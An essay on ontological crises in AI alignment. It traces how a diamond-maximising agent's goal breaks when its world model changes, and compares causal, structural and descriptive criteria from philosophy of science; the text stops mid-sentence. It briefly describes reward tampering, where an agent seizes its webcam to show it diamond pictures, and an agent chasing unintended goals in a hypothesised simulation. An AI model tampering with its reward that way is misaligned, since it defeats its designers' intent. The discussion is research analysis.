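# Deciding whether a valued object survives a change of world model: causal, structural and descriptive criteria

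## How a change of world model can leave a value without its object

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent, whether a person or a machine, has goals that refer to things its new and better picture of the world does not contain. The agent's *world model*, or ontology, consists of the kinds of things, properties and relations it uses to represent and predict the world. It normally defines its values in the same terms. When evidence leads the agent to replace the model with one whose basic terms differ (an *ontology shift*), its predictions improve, but its values may no longer apply to anything. Peter de Blanc, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, named the problem in 2011 in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. Philosophers of science had by then spent decades on an older version of the question, asking what becomes of the things scientists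 talk about when one theory replaces another.

### The diamond agent

The usual example is an agent that wants to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. It comes from Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Diamond, unlike happiness, looks easy to define, because one can measure it by counting the carbon atoms that are covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The entry also assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power and no rivals, so that any remaining failure can be attributed to the goal.

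Suppose the designers know about atoms but not about nuclei, so they build a world model in which atoms are basic. Each atom is a token with a number for its element, 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The designers then write a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to every possible state of the world, with higher numbers for states the agent prefers. This one counts the tokens numbered 6 whose lists contain exactly four other 6s. The definition is perfect within the model. The agent then does experiments and learns nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, and perhaps quantum fields underneath those, but no tokens numbered 6.

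To see what breaks, consider how such an agent chooses. For each action *a* it computes an expected utility,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) · U(*s*),

where the sum runs over the possible states *s*, P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of ending up in *s* after doing *a*, and U(*s*) is the utility of *s*. Call the set of states in the old model O₀ and the set in the new model O₁. The designers wrote U as a function from O₀ to numbers. The agent's new probabilities are probabilities of states in O₁, and U accepts no such inputs. So the sum has no value, for any action. This differs from the sum being zero. A zero would amount to a finding that the world contains no diamond, and the agent has found nothing of the kind.

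De Blanc gives a more everyday example of an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. If temperature depends on the movement of atoms and the new model has no atoms among its basic terms, the agent can no longer evaluate the region's temperature. In Wei Dai's essay *ontological crisis in humans*, a robot collects loose change around its owner's house until a prankster upgrades its world model to modern particle physics. The robot's utility function takes a list of household objects with shapes and colours as input, so it throws a domain error on the new model and the robot crashes.

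A crash is at least easy to notice. A designer who wanted to prevent it might have the utility function return some constant *c*, say zero, for any state without basic carbon atoms in it. The agent now runs, and what it does is worse. Let *p* be the small probability that it still gives to worlds in which carbon atoms are basic after all. Its expected utility becomes

EU(*a*) = (1 − *p*) · *c* + *p* · E[U | *a*, carbon is basic],

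where E[…] is the amount of old-style diamond it expects from *a* if carbon is basic. The term (1 − *p*) · *c* is the same whatever the agent does, so it cannot affect which action comes out on top. Nor can multiplying everything else by *p*, as long as *p* is above zero. An agent that gives basic carbon one chance in a billion therefore picks exactly the same actions as an agent that is certain of it. Arbital puts the equivalence the other way round: a utility function that is flat over all universes made of quarks produces the same behaviour as a probability function that rules those universes out. The agent has accepted nuclear physics as a belief and ignores it in everything it does. A mountain of diamond built from protons and neutrons is worth nothing to it, and it spends its efforts on the remote chance that the experiments misled it.

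People may do something similar. Arbital compares the agent to someone who hears that reality consists of atoms and the void, cannot find love or persons in that description, and concludes that nothing matters. The comparison is speculative as psychology, but in both cases a value attached to one representation of the world fails to attach to another.

### Rewarding percepts instead

One way to avoid this problem is to define the utility function over sensor readings instead of the outside world. An agent's theories about what lies behind its sensors may change completely, but the set of possible sequences of readings does not, so a goal stated in terms of those readings never loses its meaning. De Blanc's prime example is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its inputs, gives more weight to shorter ones,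 and picks the action with the highest expected sum of future rewards, where a reward is a number arriving on a dedicated input channel. It can switch from a theory of atoms to one of quantum fields and keep its goal, because it values only rewards, and every hypothesis it considers includes predictions about the reward channel.

The drawback is that the designers wanted changes in the world, and the number on the channel is only a proxy for them. The agent may find it easier to manipulate the number than to make those changes. According to Arbital, an agent rewarded for webcam images of diamonds can be expected to build a device that seizes the webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds. No discovery in physics will disrupt this agent's goal, but that goal concerns images rather than diamonds.

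If the designers kept AIXI's way of learning and tried to have it count the diamonds inside its best hypothesis, they would not know where to look. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, which it judges only by their output. The best one may well contain a model of the world accurate down to the atom, but there is no general way to inspect an arbitrary program and determine how many diamonds it represents. Arbital therefore distinguishes an *unknown substrate* (nobody is sure what diamonds ultimately consist of) from an *unknown representation* (the designers know what diamonds are but cannot find them in the agent's model).

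An agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it overturns physics, and a goal written for the old representation fails in either case. The difficulty is not confined to ideal agents. *OPINE-World* (2026), a system for the interactive puzzle environments of the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, starts with a list of available actions and infers the types of object, their properties and their relations itself. De Blanc observes that programmers can assign utilities by hand only over an ontology they understand, which they usually do if they designed it but may not if the agent learned it.

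### Staying inside the old terms

A fair objection to the account so far is that a well-designed agent would have no reason to swap one ontology for another. Suppose its designers specify the utility function in the same terms as the prior, meaning the probabilities the agent gives to its hypotheses before it has seen any evidence. Evidence then moves probability from one hypothesis to another, but every hypothesis describes a world to which the utility function applies, so no state ever lacks a value. On this view, an ontological crisis is a result of bad design, and the coin-collecting robot had one only because somebody tampered with it.

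The objection is mathematically correct, since the agent never faces an undefined sum. But it does face evidence that fits none of its natural hypotheses, and it must either become more and more confused or, if its stock of hypotheses is rich enough, explain the evidence in the old terms. Arbital illustrates the richer case with AIXI-atomic, an agent that considers only universes made of classical atoms. The example requires some generous assumptions. Classical physics was already wrong about familiar phenomena (it predicted that a hot body should radiate without limit at short wavelengths), so the simulated laws include ad hoc corrections for whatever the designers had observed. The agent also runs on a single impermeable computer inside each simulated universe, and it knows how to translate simulated light falling on its webcam into webcam data. Under these assumptions, it can count the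 carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours in any future it considers, weight the counts by probability, and act to raise the total.

In the actual universe, AIXI-atomic would see the results of quantum experiments but could not conclude that atoms have parts. According to Arbital, the simplest hypothesis left to it is that an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the outer universe that contains the computer. It is hard to say what it would do to achieve this, but it would almost certainly not be what the designers intended.

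So the fixed ontology prevents a crisis for the agent, but the designers still have the same failure as before, an agent that cares only about worlds where carbon is fundamental. They could build in quantum mechanics instead, but they would then be relying on current physics being final. Human beings have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and Arbital reasonably asks that anyone relying on this at least mark it as an assumption.

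A better reply is that the designers were wrong to write the goal in terms of physics. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest that everything humans value exists only in high-level models, such as those that contain tables and chairs. Because people do not define their values at the level of atoms, they can keep them when the theory of atoms changes. Jewellers, for example, did not have to translate what they wanted into new terms when the neutron was discovered. *Ontological crisis in humans* similarly describes people as leaving their everyday ontology and values alone and consulting the formulas of physics when a prediction calls for it.

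This largely explains why humans so rarely crash. It helps less with an agent that will act on what it learns at the lower level. That agent still has to translate between levels, because it must know which arrangements of particles count as the diamond in its high-level model. High-level models change too, and Demski and Garrabrant say in a footnote that they would like to be able to say something about that case. Dai doubts that the everyday ontology would still work in a future where people run as many copies or merge into group minds.

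By common sense, the diamond agent should conclude that a carbon atom was always a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, that a covalent bond is a sharing of electrons, and that it should now count those structures. Arbital calls finding a general rule that produces this result the *utility rebinding* problem, and reports no candidate formulas. That is slightly too pessimistic, since de Blanc had already proposed one for small finite models. His formula matches new states to old ones by their structure, though he called it ad hoc.

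Rebinding also assumes that there is something to rebind to. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, considers a system with the goal of locating someone's sister, when the person has no sister. Better translation can't solve this problem, and a system that settled on another woman as the closest match would have made a mistake. The sister seems never to have existed, unlike carbon, which seems to have been given a new description. After an ontology shift, an agent has to know which kind of case it is in, and it can't tell just from the old word's absence from the new model.

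### The same question about scientific terms

Philosophers of science came to this question through a debate about what a theory's success shows. Scientific realists hold that successful theories are at least approximately true, partly because their concepts "latch on to" real properties that causally underpin their use (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Scientific Realism and Antirealism*). Otherwise, realists say, the success of science would be a miracle. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, replied with a list of twelve once-successful theories whose central terms, according to current science, refer to nothing. The list includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of medicine, phlogiston (which chemists thought burning bodies gave off), caloric (a fluid of heat) and the optical ether (the medium in which light was thought to travel as a wave).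 The ether is the most awkward case for realists because Fresnel's ether theory predicted an unexpected bright spot at the centre of a circular disc's shadow, and the spot was observed. Conversely, the chemical atomism of the eighteenth century, which by the realists' own account was about something real, was so unsuccessful that most chemists gave it up. If Laudan is right, a term's usefulness to an agent in its old model is poor evidence that the term ever referred to anything.

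Realists therefore need to say when a term keeps its *referent*, the thing it picks out. Psillos, in *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, first shortens the list by admitting only theories from mature sciences that made novel predictions. This removes the humours but leaves caloric and the optical ether, so he must also argue that later science kept the parts of those theories that were responsible for their success, and that central terms of past theories can still refer to things that present science recognises. Hardin and Rosenberg, in *In defense of convergent realism* (1982), offer realists a choice between allowing that a theory can be approximately true though its central terms refer to nothing, and adopting an account of reference on which the old terms did refer. Laudan reports that Hilary Putnam had used a principle of charity, under which a term refers if something approximately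 fits what the theory says about it. By this test, Bohr's "electron" and Dalton's "atom" refer, although both men were wrong about a good deal, while "phlogiston" and "aether" do not. But if the fit may be loose enough, "aether" refers to the electromagnetic field. A realist who has to account for the list might accept that result, but an agent that used a rule on which every term keeps its referent could never discover that it had been looking for a sister who does not exist.

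### Three criteria and three questions

The philosophers' answers suggest three rules an agent could apply to what it values. Each rule is a *persistence criterion*, which determines whether a valued object exists in the new world model and, if so, what it is in that model.

- **Causal:** the object persists if the new model contains the thing that was causally responsible for the samples or phenomena to which the old term was tied.
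- **Structural:** the object persists if something in the new model stands in the same relations, or nearly the same, as the object stood in before.
- **Descriptive:** the object persists if something in the new model fits enough of the old description.

A mistaken criterion can lead to *false persistence*, in which the agent goes on valuing something that is not the valued object, or *false loss*, in which it stops valuing something that is the valued object. An agent that accepted the nearest woman as the missing sister would show false persistence. The agent that stops valuing diamond because diamond turns out to contain protons suffers a false loss.

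When an agent's world model changes, it is easy to confuse three questions: what its term "diamond" referred to, what the new model contains, and what the agent should go on valuing. The answer to the first depends on the term and its history, perhaps on the stones the designers had in front of them, and need not change because the agent has learned some physics. The answer to the second can be unhelpful even when the diamonds are physically present. A model described in terms of quantum fields has no entry for gemstones, so the agent has to work out which patterns in the fields are the diamonds.

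An agent may settle what a term refers to and find the referent in its new model, yet still not know how much to value it. Arbital's example is carbon-14, which has six protons and forms the same kinds of bond as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. An agent that knew only about atoms never had occasion to decide whether it cared about neutrons. The entry compares this with asking how much to care about chimpanzees after learning that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have many of the same ones. People can know every relevant fact about the chimpanzee frontal cortex and still disagree, so a rule that redefines "person" in terms of brain regions implies an answer about chimpanzees, even if its author did not notice. The common advice to carry old values over by default addresses this question, and an agent can follow it only after finding the referent in the new model.

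## What to record before the shift, and the cases a criterion must get right

A persistence criterion compares something in the old world model with something in the new one. After an ontology shift, the agent can make this comparison only if someone kept the relevant parts of the old model. The causal, structural and descriptive criteria use different records, so designers who do not yet know which criterion they will trust should keep the records for all three.

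### The inputs

The causal criterion needs samples, such as a drawer of stones that the designers labelled "diamond", and a record of how the stones got their labels. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* explains why the labels alone are not enough. In its example, one person puts objects on a pedestal in front of an AI's webcam, and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. A causal chain runs from the farm to the strawberry, the pedestal, the observer's judgement, her hand and the button press. Several concepts sort the labelled cases correctly, including "strawberry", "thing from a strawberry farm", "thing that makes her think of a strawberry" and "whatever gets the button pressed". Concepts from later in the chain even fit better. If she slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, a theory of button presses can explain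 the label, while no fact about strawberries can.

An agent that kept only stones and labels could not tell diamonds from things that reliably get a jeweller to write "diamond" on an envelope. It also needs a record of how the labels were produced to know the links in the causal chain, though that record doesn't settle which link the designers meant.

The record should also cover how people obtained and tested the samples. Hao argues in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that this practical knowledge survives changes of theory when much else does not. Physicists in the early twentieth century could not have said exactly where their theory of the electron would break down, because they would have needed the next theory to know. But they knew how to build a cloud chamber (a vessel of vapour in which charged particles leave visible tracks), and anyone who follows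 their instructions today will still detect electrons. Such a record will contain irrelevant details, perhaps including the hemisphere where the first chambers stood, but Hao thinks it better to write down too much than too little.

Hao adapts an example from Berent Enç that shows the problem with recording too little. Smith finds his lettuces destroyed one morning and gives the name "Snowwhite" to whatever did it. The next morning he finds his teacup broken. If he noted only the damage to the lettuces, he has no grounds for saying whether Snowwhite broke the cup. Tooth marks and footprints would have given him some evidence, but only if he had examined them on the first morning.

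Sometimes there are no samples to keep. When Murray Gell-Mann proposed quarks in 1964, no particular experimental phenomenon was closely tied to the proposal. On Hao's account, "quark" at that time referred to whatever fitted Gell-Mann's description, and would have referred to nothing if nothing fitted. Later experiments supplied the missing connection to observed phenomena. An agent that values something it knows only by description is like a physicist in 1964, with no samples to which it could apply the causal criterion.

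For the structural criterion, the agent needs a record of diamond's relations: which atoms bond to which, how the crystal responds to heat or a blow, and what the old model predicted in each case. The obvious way to preserve them is to keep a working copy of the old model. If the agent keeps only the fact that each carbon atom has four carbon neighbours, it may later find several patterns that satisfy that relation equally well.

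The descriptive criterion needs a list of what the agent believed about diamond, and the list is much more useful if it distinguishes tested beliefs from untested ones. Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, separates the descriptions that apply within the range where a physical theory has proved accurate from those that reach beyond it. Ernest Rutherford's scattering experiments, for example, supported claims about the effective size and mass of the atomic nucleus, but not the claim that it was a point. The diamond agent's old model implied that diamond is hard, which people had measured, and that its atoms have no parts, which nobody had tested. If the list doesn't mark this difference, the discovery of protons will seem to refute something the agent knew about diamond.

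The last input is the reason for valuing the object. The designers might have wanted diamond for cutting tools, for its beauty, or for no further reason. The agent can apply all three criteria without knowing the reason, but will need it for cases like carbon-14. Designers are also most likely to omit this input, since a utility function assigns values without recording the reasons for them.

### Possible verdicts

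In the simplest case, the agent finds one successor. Two old terms may turn out to have the same successor, as when physicists learned that the "beta particles" given off in radioactive decay were electrons. An agent that had valued beta particles and electrons separately would then have to avoid counting them twice.

The agent may instead find several candidates. Galileo used "heaviness" for whatever makes bodies near the Earth fall. According to Rivat, the cause could be a property of the falling bodies, a force between them and the Earth, the curvature of space-time, or a collection of gravitons, depending on the scale at which one looks. In other cases, two people use the same word for different things. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli called an undetected particle in beta decay a "neutron", and in 1932 James Chadwick used the same name for the heavy neutral particle he had discovered. Pauli's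 particle is now called the neutrino. These were two terms from the start, so nothing split. An agent will not confuse them if it files its records by grounding event, the contact that first tied a term to its referent.

A partial successor covers only some of what the old term covered. In *Making Full Use of Heterogeneous Reference Potential*, Thorsteinsson (2017) takes up Hartry Field's idea of partial reference as one way to describe such cases. Philip Kitcher treats each use of a word separately, so a scientist's word may refer on one occasion and not on another.

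Finally, the valued object may have no successor in the new world model. An agent needs to distinguish concluding this from not having found a successor yet, because only the conclusion is a reason to stop looking.

### Requirements on a criterion

A usable criterion must allow the verdict that an object has no successor in the new world model. Hao points out that if "phlogiston" had meant whatever causes combustion, it would have referred to oxygen, and "phlogiston exists" would have been trivially true. Almost every phenomenon has some cause, so a rule that accepts any cause will give almost every term a successor.

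A criterion must also tolerate mistakes in the old theory, since otherwise every advance in physics would wrongly count as the loss of a valued object. Putnam's charitable principle, which lets Bohr's "electron" refer but not "phlogiston", is meant to prevent this. It assumes that speakers whose description fits nothing would have accepted a reasonable reformulation, as Bohr did in his later work. The verdicts are plausible, but Hao objects that Putnam gives no test of what is reasonable, and the old theory's success can't be the test, because phlogiston theory was successful too. A person can perhaps rely on a sense of what is reasonable, but an agent can't apply the principle until somebody specifies what counts as reasonable.

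A criterion must then choose among the candidates that remain. A very detailed description will probably fit nothing after a change of theory, while a very sparse one will fit too many things. Hao's standard is that, under the recorded experimental conditions, all members of one kind and nothing else should have the recorded properties. A criterion can still return several candidates. If the drawer of samples contains two kinds of stone, the agent should report two kinds. But several candidates should not survive merely because the rule is too loose to separate them.

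The hardest requirement is that the criterion work before anyone knows the next theory. Rivat calls this "Stanford's challenge", after the philosopher Kyle Stanford. Hao attributes to Iikawa and Sasaki (2024) the proposal that a term refers to whatever uniquely satisfies the core causal descriptions that the relevant *future* theory associates with it. This proposal fails the requirement because nobody can apply it to a theory that has no successor yet, though it may be a good way to write history.

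An agent is slightly better off than a scientific realist, who has to say now which current terms refer, because the agent can wait until it has a new model to search. But it can't wait for the model after that, which may overturn the new one as well. It also has to decide in advance which descriptions are essential and how close a match must be, because designers who can adjust those settings after seeing the candidates can get almost any verdict they want.

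### Four historical cases

**The electron.** In 1897 J. J. Thomson described "corpuscles" in cathode rays that carried negative charge and had a mass-to-charge ratio about 1,400 times smaller than that of a hydrogen atom. Physicists later assumed that electrons had a definite position and momentum at all times, and a fixed mass and charge. Quantum mechanics contradicts the first assumption, and quantum field theory has made the second contentious. In relativistic versions of the theory, electrons are not strictly localisable or countable. Yet few people conclude that Thomson's corpuscles never existed. *Physics Today*'s *Are There Really Electrons?*, published a century after his work, holds that the evidence had by then persuaded all but the most stubborn sceptics. The expected verdict is that the electron persists, and the case tests how much error in the earlier description a criterion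 can tolerate.

**Phlogiston.** Eighteenth-century chemists held that combustible bodies and metals contain phlogiston, and that they release it when they burn or when strong heating turns a metal to powder (calcination). They had good evidence that something was exchanged, but Rivat argues that they had no independent evidence about what it was or which way it went. Metals usually gain weight when calcined, which is hard to explain if they are losing a substance, and a common reply was that phlogiston was lighter than air. The advocates of oxygen studied a wider range of reactions, including the burning of sulphur and phosphorus in closed vessels, and concluded that the metal takes something in. Most philosophers therefore think "phlogiston" refers to nothing. Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, is more favourable to the theory as a whole, arguing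 that it got some of the causal structure of the world right and that some of its central terms can count as referring.

**Dephlogisticated air.** In 1774 Joseph Priestley focused sunlight on mercuric oxide and collected a gas that he judged "five or six times better than common air" for breathing and burning. He thought it supported combustion so well because it contained no phlogiston and could therefore absorb more. Modern chemists can use his method to make oxygen, and Hao concludes that Priestley referred to oxygen when he described the gas in his jar, even though his explanation was wrong. Kitcher, who assesses each use of the term separately, agrees about those occasions but says that Priestley referred to nothing when he meant whatever fit the phlogiston theorists' description. The case is useful because a record of what Priestley did supports a different verdict from a record of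 what he believed.

The test case is the nineteenth-century **luminiferous ether**, which in Maxwell's theory was mechanical and had a molecular structure. The word "ether" is much older. Votsis (2024), in *Taking up space*, traces it through Aristotle's unchanging fifth element, the spherical particles that filled Descartes' universe, and a medium whose varying density Newton thought might explain gravity. The nineteenth-century ether survived until 1905, when Einstein declared it superfluous (Torretti 2007, *Getting rid of the Ether*). Scholars dispute whether physicists discarded the object or redescribed it. According to a 1975 review of *Fields of Force*, William Berkson's history of electromagnetism, Einstein reinterpreted the medium, which then came to be called the "field". Hardin and Rosenberg, and later Psillos, also allow "ether" to refer to the electromagnetic field. Rivat disagrees,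 arguing that the field has neither the mechanical nature nor the molecular constitution that made the ether a distinct thing. Without those properties, he argues, the remaining description fits too many things, including a background space-time with photons in it.

### Why these verdicts are an imperfect standard

Counting how many of the four verdicts a criterion reproduces is a flawed way to score it, because philosophers reached those verdicts already knowing the later science. Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, presses this point against Psillos, who counts "ether" as referring because he leaves its mechanical nature out of the core description. Psillos needs this result, since he accepts that the ether was essential to the success of the wave theories. Stanford suspects that a realist in this position will choose the core description partly to fit current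 physics. He also observes that nineteenth-century physicists had asked whether anything non-mechanical could play the ether's role, and had concluded that it could not. If they could not identify the core of their own concept, an agent will have trouble identifying the core of its own. Thorsteinsson raises a similar "retrospection problem" for Kitcher, whose account fixes reference by beliefs that somebody selects afterwards.

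Testing a criterion on these cases is therefore partly circular. Its author may have designed it to match the accepted verdicts, and a future theory may change those verdicts. The electron and phlogiston are still reasonable tests, since a criterion that discards the electron or keeps phlogiston would need a strong defense. It makes less sense to reject a criterion over the ether, because there is no agreed verdict on it.

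One can reduce the problem by applying the criterion using only what people knew at the time. Rivat tries to do this. He argues that diffraction and interference gave nineteenth-century physicists good evidence that light behaves like a wave over large distances, but that they had no experimental access to the fine structure of any medium, and so had no good reason even then to think that "ether" referred. This is a fairer test, though Rivat, too, knows the later physics. How scientists used each other's terms is also evidence. According to *Reference Natural Kinds and Elements*, a study of late eighteenth-century practice, some chemists used "dephlogisticated air" interchangeably with rival theorists' names for oxygen, recognizing without twentieth-century chemistry that they were discussing the same gas.

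### Five objects for the diamond agent

The diamond agent allows a cleaner test, because before the shift its designers wrote down what they wanted. The table lists five objects the agent might meet afterwards.

| Object | Atoms | Bonds | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural diamond | Carbon, about 1.1% of it carbon-13 | Each carbon to four carbons | Often clear; very hard |
| Carbon-13 diamond | Carbon with seven neutrons instead of the usual six | Each carbon to four carbons | Can be clear; very hard |
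| Carbonado | Carbon, in many small crystals grown together | Each carbon to four carbons within a crystal | Black and opaque |
| Silicon crystal | Silicon | Each silicon to four silicons | Grey and opaque |
| Moissanite | Silicon and carbon in equal numbers | Each carbon to four silicons, and the reverse | Clear; hard |

The old utility function counted carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours, so it applies to every row. It counts natural diamond, carbon-13 diamond and carbonado, and assigns no value to silicon or moissanite. A criterion that carries the designers' goal across the shift should at least start from the same division, and each of the last four objects tests it in a different way. Silicon has the same type of lattice as diamond but the wrong element. Moissanite could pass for diamond in a ring, but none of its carbon atoms are bonded to each other. Carbonado has the right atoms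 and bonds but looks almost nothing like what most people picture as diamond.

Carbon-13 is the least settled of the five because, as with carbon-14, nobody had decided whether neutrons matter. About one carbon atom in ninety is carbon-13, so excluding it would force the agent to lower the value it assigns to nearly every natural diamond. Carbonado raises the question of whether the original function was right. If the designers wanted clear gemstones and used the bond count as a convenient proxy, their function was wrong about carbonado before anyone discovered the nucleus, and an agent that preserves the function exactly will also preserve that mistake.

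## Following the causal chain back to what the concept was tracking

Most people who talk about diamonds could not explain how a diamond differs from moissanite. Their word still refers to diamonds, and they have a legitimate complaint if a jeweller sells them moissanite instead. The causal-historical theory of reference, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s, explains this by holding that a term's history connects it to its referent, even if its users are wrong about most of the referent's properties.

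The theory has two parts, called grounding and borrowing in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms* (Reinikainen, 2024). In *grounding*, a speaker who perceives an object uses a term to refer to it. In *borrowing*, people who have never encountered the object pick up the term from someone who has, and pass it on. They don't need to learn a true description of the object or remember who taught them the term. Kripke's example is a man who knows only that Richard Feynman is a famous physicist, which is equally true of Murray Gell-Mann. When the man uses Feynman's name, he still refers to Feynman, because the name reached him through a chain of speakers that began with Feynman's parents. The philosopher Michael Devitt added *multiple grounding*, in which speakers continue to ground a term after the first occasion. If "diamond" has thousands of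 groundings, one piece of glass among the early samples will not change what the word refers to.

For Putnam, a word for a kind also applies to things nobody has encountered, as long as they have the same underlying nature as the samples. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) retells his best-known argument, which concerns a planet called Twin Earth, where a liquid looks and behaves just like water but consists of another compound, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water". Yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids that each population has been using it for.

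### Four steps for an agent

As a persistence criterion, the theory gives an agent the following procedure:

1. Retrieve the samples that grounded the value term, together with the record of how people labelled them.
2. Trace the samples' observed properties back to a common cause.
3. Identify that cause in the terms of the new world model.
4. Extend the old value to everything of the same kind.

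Suppose the diamond agent has learned nuclear physics and returns to the drawer of stones that its designers labelled "diamond". Its new model attributes the stones' hardness and the way they bend light to a lattice of nuclei, each with six protons and each sharing electrons with four neighbours. The agent now values that lattice wherever it occurs. This includes carbonado, which is black, even if every stone in the drawer is clear, and excludes silicon crystal. It also excludes moissanite, provided that nobody put any in the drawer. The agent never has to apply the old utility function to the new model's states, so the undefined sum does not arise.

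The second step requires a model that represents causes. AIXI's hypotheses need not represent them in a readable form, but its designers could restrict the hypotheses to dynamic Bayesian networks, which represent the world as variables that influence one another over time. A program could then search the network for the cause of an observation. But this may not be enough, because the network that predicts best might do so by simulating another program, and the stones would be hidden inside the simulation.

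The procedure is also narrower than the theory it comes from. According to Hoefer and Martí's *Realism, Reference & Perspective*, the theory requires later uses of a term to be causally linked to earlier ones, but does not require the referent to have caused the samples or the phenomenon that led people to introduce the term. For example, physicists introduced "neutrino" to account for energy and angular momentum that seemed to be missing in beta decay, not to name the cause of something they had observed. An agent that valued neutrinos then would have had no samples to start from.

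### The causes of pictures of diamonds

Suppose the designers have ten thousand photographs labelled "diamond" but no stones, and they tell the agent to value the causes of those pictures. The agent works backwards from an image file to the signal from a camera's sensor, then to the light that entered the lens, and then to the stone that reflected it. If it stops there, it can examine the stone, find the carbon lattice, and value that.

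Unlike an agent rewarded for webcam images of diamonds, this agent gains nothing by putting a picture in front of its camera, because the picture did not cause the original photographs. But this holds only if the goal refers to those particular photographs. If the designers ask for "whatever causes pictures of diamonds", a projector that the agent builds to display such pictures also qualifies. The causal-historical theory supports the safer wording, because it holds that past samples fix what "diamond" refers to, so a machine that later produces the same appearance does not become a diamond.

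### How much error reference can survive

The main attraction of the causal criterion is that it lets an object survive even when the agent's old beliefs about it were badly wrong. Early dinosaur researchers described *Megalosaurus* as an amphibious, four-legged animal up to 22 metres long. It was a land animal about six metres long that walked on its hind legs. Physicists treated having no mass as central to what a neutrino was, until they discovered in 1998 that neutrinos have mass. Hoefer and Martí use both cases to show that scientists can be wrong about the properties they consider most important and still be talking about something real. Kripke went further and suggested that if cats turned out to be demons, we should say that cats are not animals, rather than that there are no cats.

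The discovery of protons therefore cannot cause a false loss for the diamond agent. Its designers believed that carbon atoms have no parts, but that belief did not help connect the word "diamond" to the stones.

Hoefer and Martí imagine a history in which J. J. Thomson and his colleagues believed that electrons vary in mass and charge and are not components of atoms. Their only true beliefs about electrons would then have been that they are negatively charged and make up cathode rays. Those beliefs don't single out electrons, because the tubes of the time also contained negative ions. Hoefer and Martí think that this Thomson would still have been talking about electrons. That may be right, but causal contact alone doesn't explain why he would have meant electrons rather than ions, since he was in causal contact with both.

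They also expect revolutions in fundamental physics and decline to defend its current theories. But they are confident that no future theory will overturn the existence of stable atoms composed mostly of electrons, protons and neutrons, because scientists have too many independent ways of detecting and manipulating them. If so, the diamond agent should be able to find its referent again after the next shift, whatever protons turn out to be made of.

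### Some cause always exists

Under a criterion this tolerant, a valued object may never count as lost, because the agent will nearly always find some cause at the second step of the procedure, as Hao's point about "phlogiston" and combustion suggested. The agent looking for a sister who does not exist, for example, might trace its belief in her to a clerical error in a birth register. If it followed the procedure literally, it would then have to value clerical errors.

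Hoefer and Martí reply that the objection treats naming as a single event. They regard it as a process in which a community gradually acquires *epistemic handles* on a thing, meaning ways to detect, produce, measure or otherwise interact with it. Scientists' handles on viruses include electron microscopes and laboratory cultures. Hoefer and Martí deny that handles are just descriptions, pointing out that describing how the parts of an engine interact does not move the car.

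On their account, chemists introduced "phlogiston" with a description that fitted nothing. They then found what seemed to be ways of identifying it, partly by connecting it with the metallic appearance of metals. As experiments accumulated, these turned out not to pick out the same thing, so chemists never established a practice of referring to anything by the word. An agent could similarly refuse to accept a cause until several independent methods identify it. Diamond would easily meet this requirement, since scratch tests, measurements of heat conduction and X-ray images all lead to the same lattice.

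However, Hoefer and Martí also allow for a history in which "phlogiston" succeeded. If nobody had coined "oxygen", a chemist might have proposed that burning things absorb phlogiston from the air instead of releasing it, and the word might have come to refer to oxygen. They cite Hasok Chang's suggestion that the word could instead have referred to chemical potential energy or free electrons. So whether the term acquires a referent depends partly on what chemists decide to do with the word, and not only on the facts about combustion. This is acceptable for chemists because they only need to agree on a vocabulary, but an agent that made the same decision about its own value term would be choosing its goal.

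Reinikainen handles failure differently and concedes more. He accepts that for highly theoretical terms such as "phlogiston", only a false description can explain why the term refers to nothing. If he is right, the causal criterion needs an addition for these terms, perhaps a requirement that the cause behave as the old theory claimed. But he thinks causes are enough for observable kinds such as water, gold or cats. He borrows the idea of a *super-explanatory property* from Godman, Mallozzi and Papineau, and uses it for a property that explains the great majority of a kind's readily perceived properties and why they occur together. Water's molecular structure is one, since it explains water's boiling point, its freezing point and why so many things dissolve in it. Reinikainen argues that a term for an observable kind fails to refer when the samples share no such property. On this view, "witch"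 refers to nothing because the people accused of witchcraft were unlucky individuals with no common nature to explain why they belonged together.

This test would help the diamond agent. If the drawer held diamond, glass and quartz in equal amounts, the agent would find no single structure behind the stones' properties. It could then report, without consulting its old beliefs about diamonds, that "diamond" had never picked out a kind. But the test doesn't specify how much the samples must have in common. Reinikainen notes that most of the accused witches were women, and admits he knows of no general answer to how much similarity is enough.

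The test can also find a referent where many people would expect there to be none. In a thought experiment by Amie Thomasson, ornithologists name a new bird the "Key sparrow" and later learn that every specimen was a robot planted by a birdwatcher. Thomasson thinks we would conclude that there are no Key sparrows. Reinikainen thinks the ornithologists accidentally named the robots, which share a maker and a design. His view is defensible as a claim about language, but a conservation agent that valued Key sparrows and followed his account would start protecting robots, which almost certainly nobody wanted.

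### Where to stop along the chain

Even when the samples have a common cause, they have many other causes too. The photographs of diamonds came from signals, the signals from light, the light from stones, and the stones from carbon under high pressure deep in the Earth. The agent can't work out which of these causes its designers meant from the idea of a cause alone.

More data of the same sort will not help. Call the stone *S*, the light *L* and the camera signal *C*, and suppose that the stone affects the signal only through the light. Then

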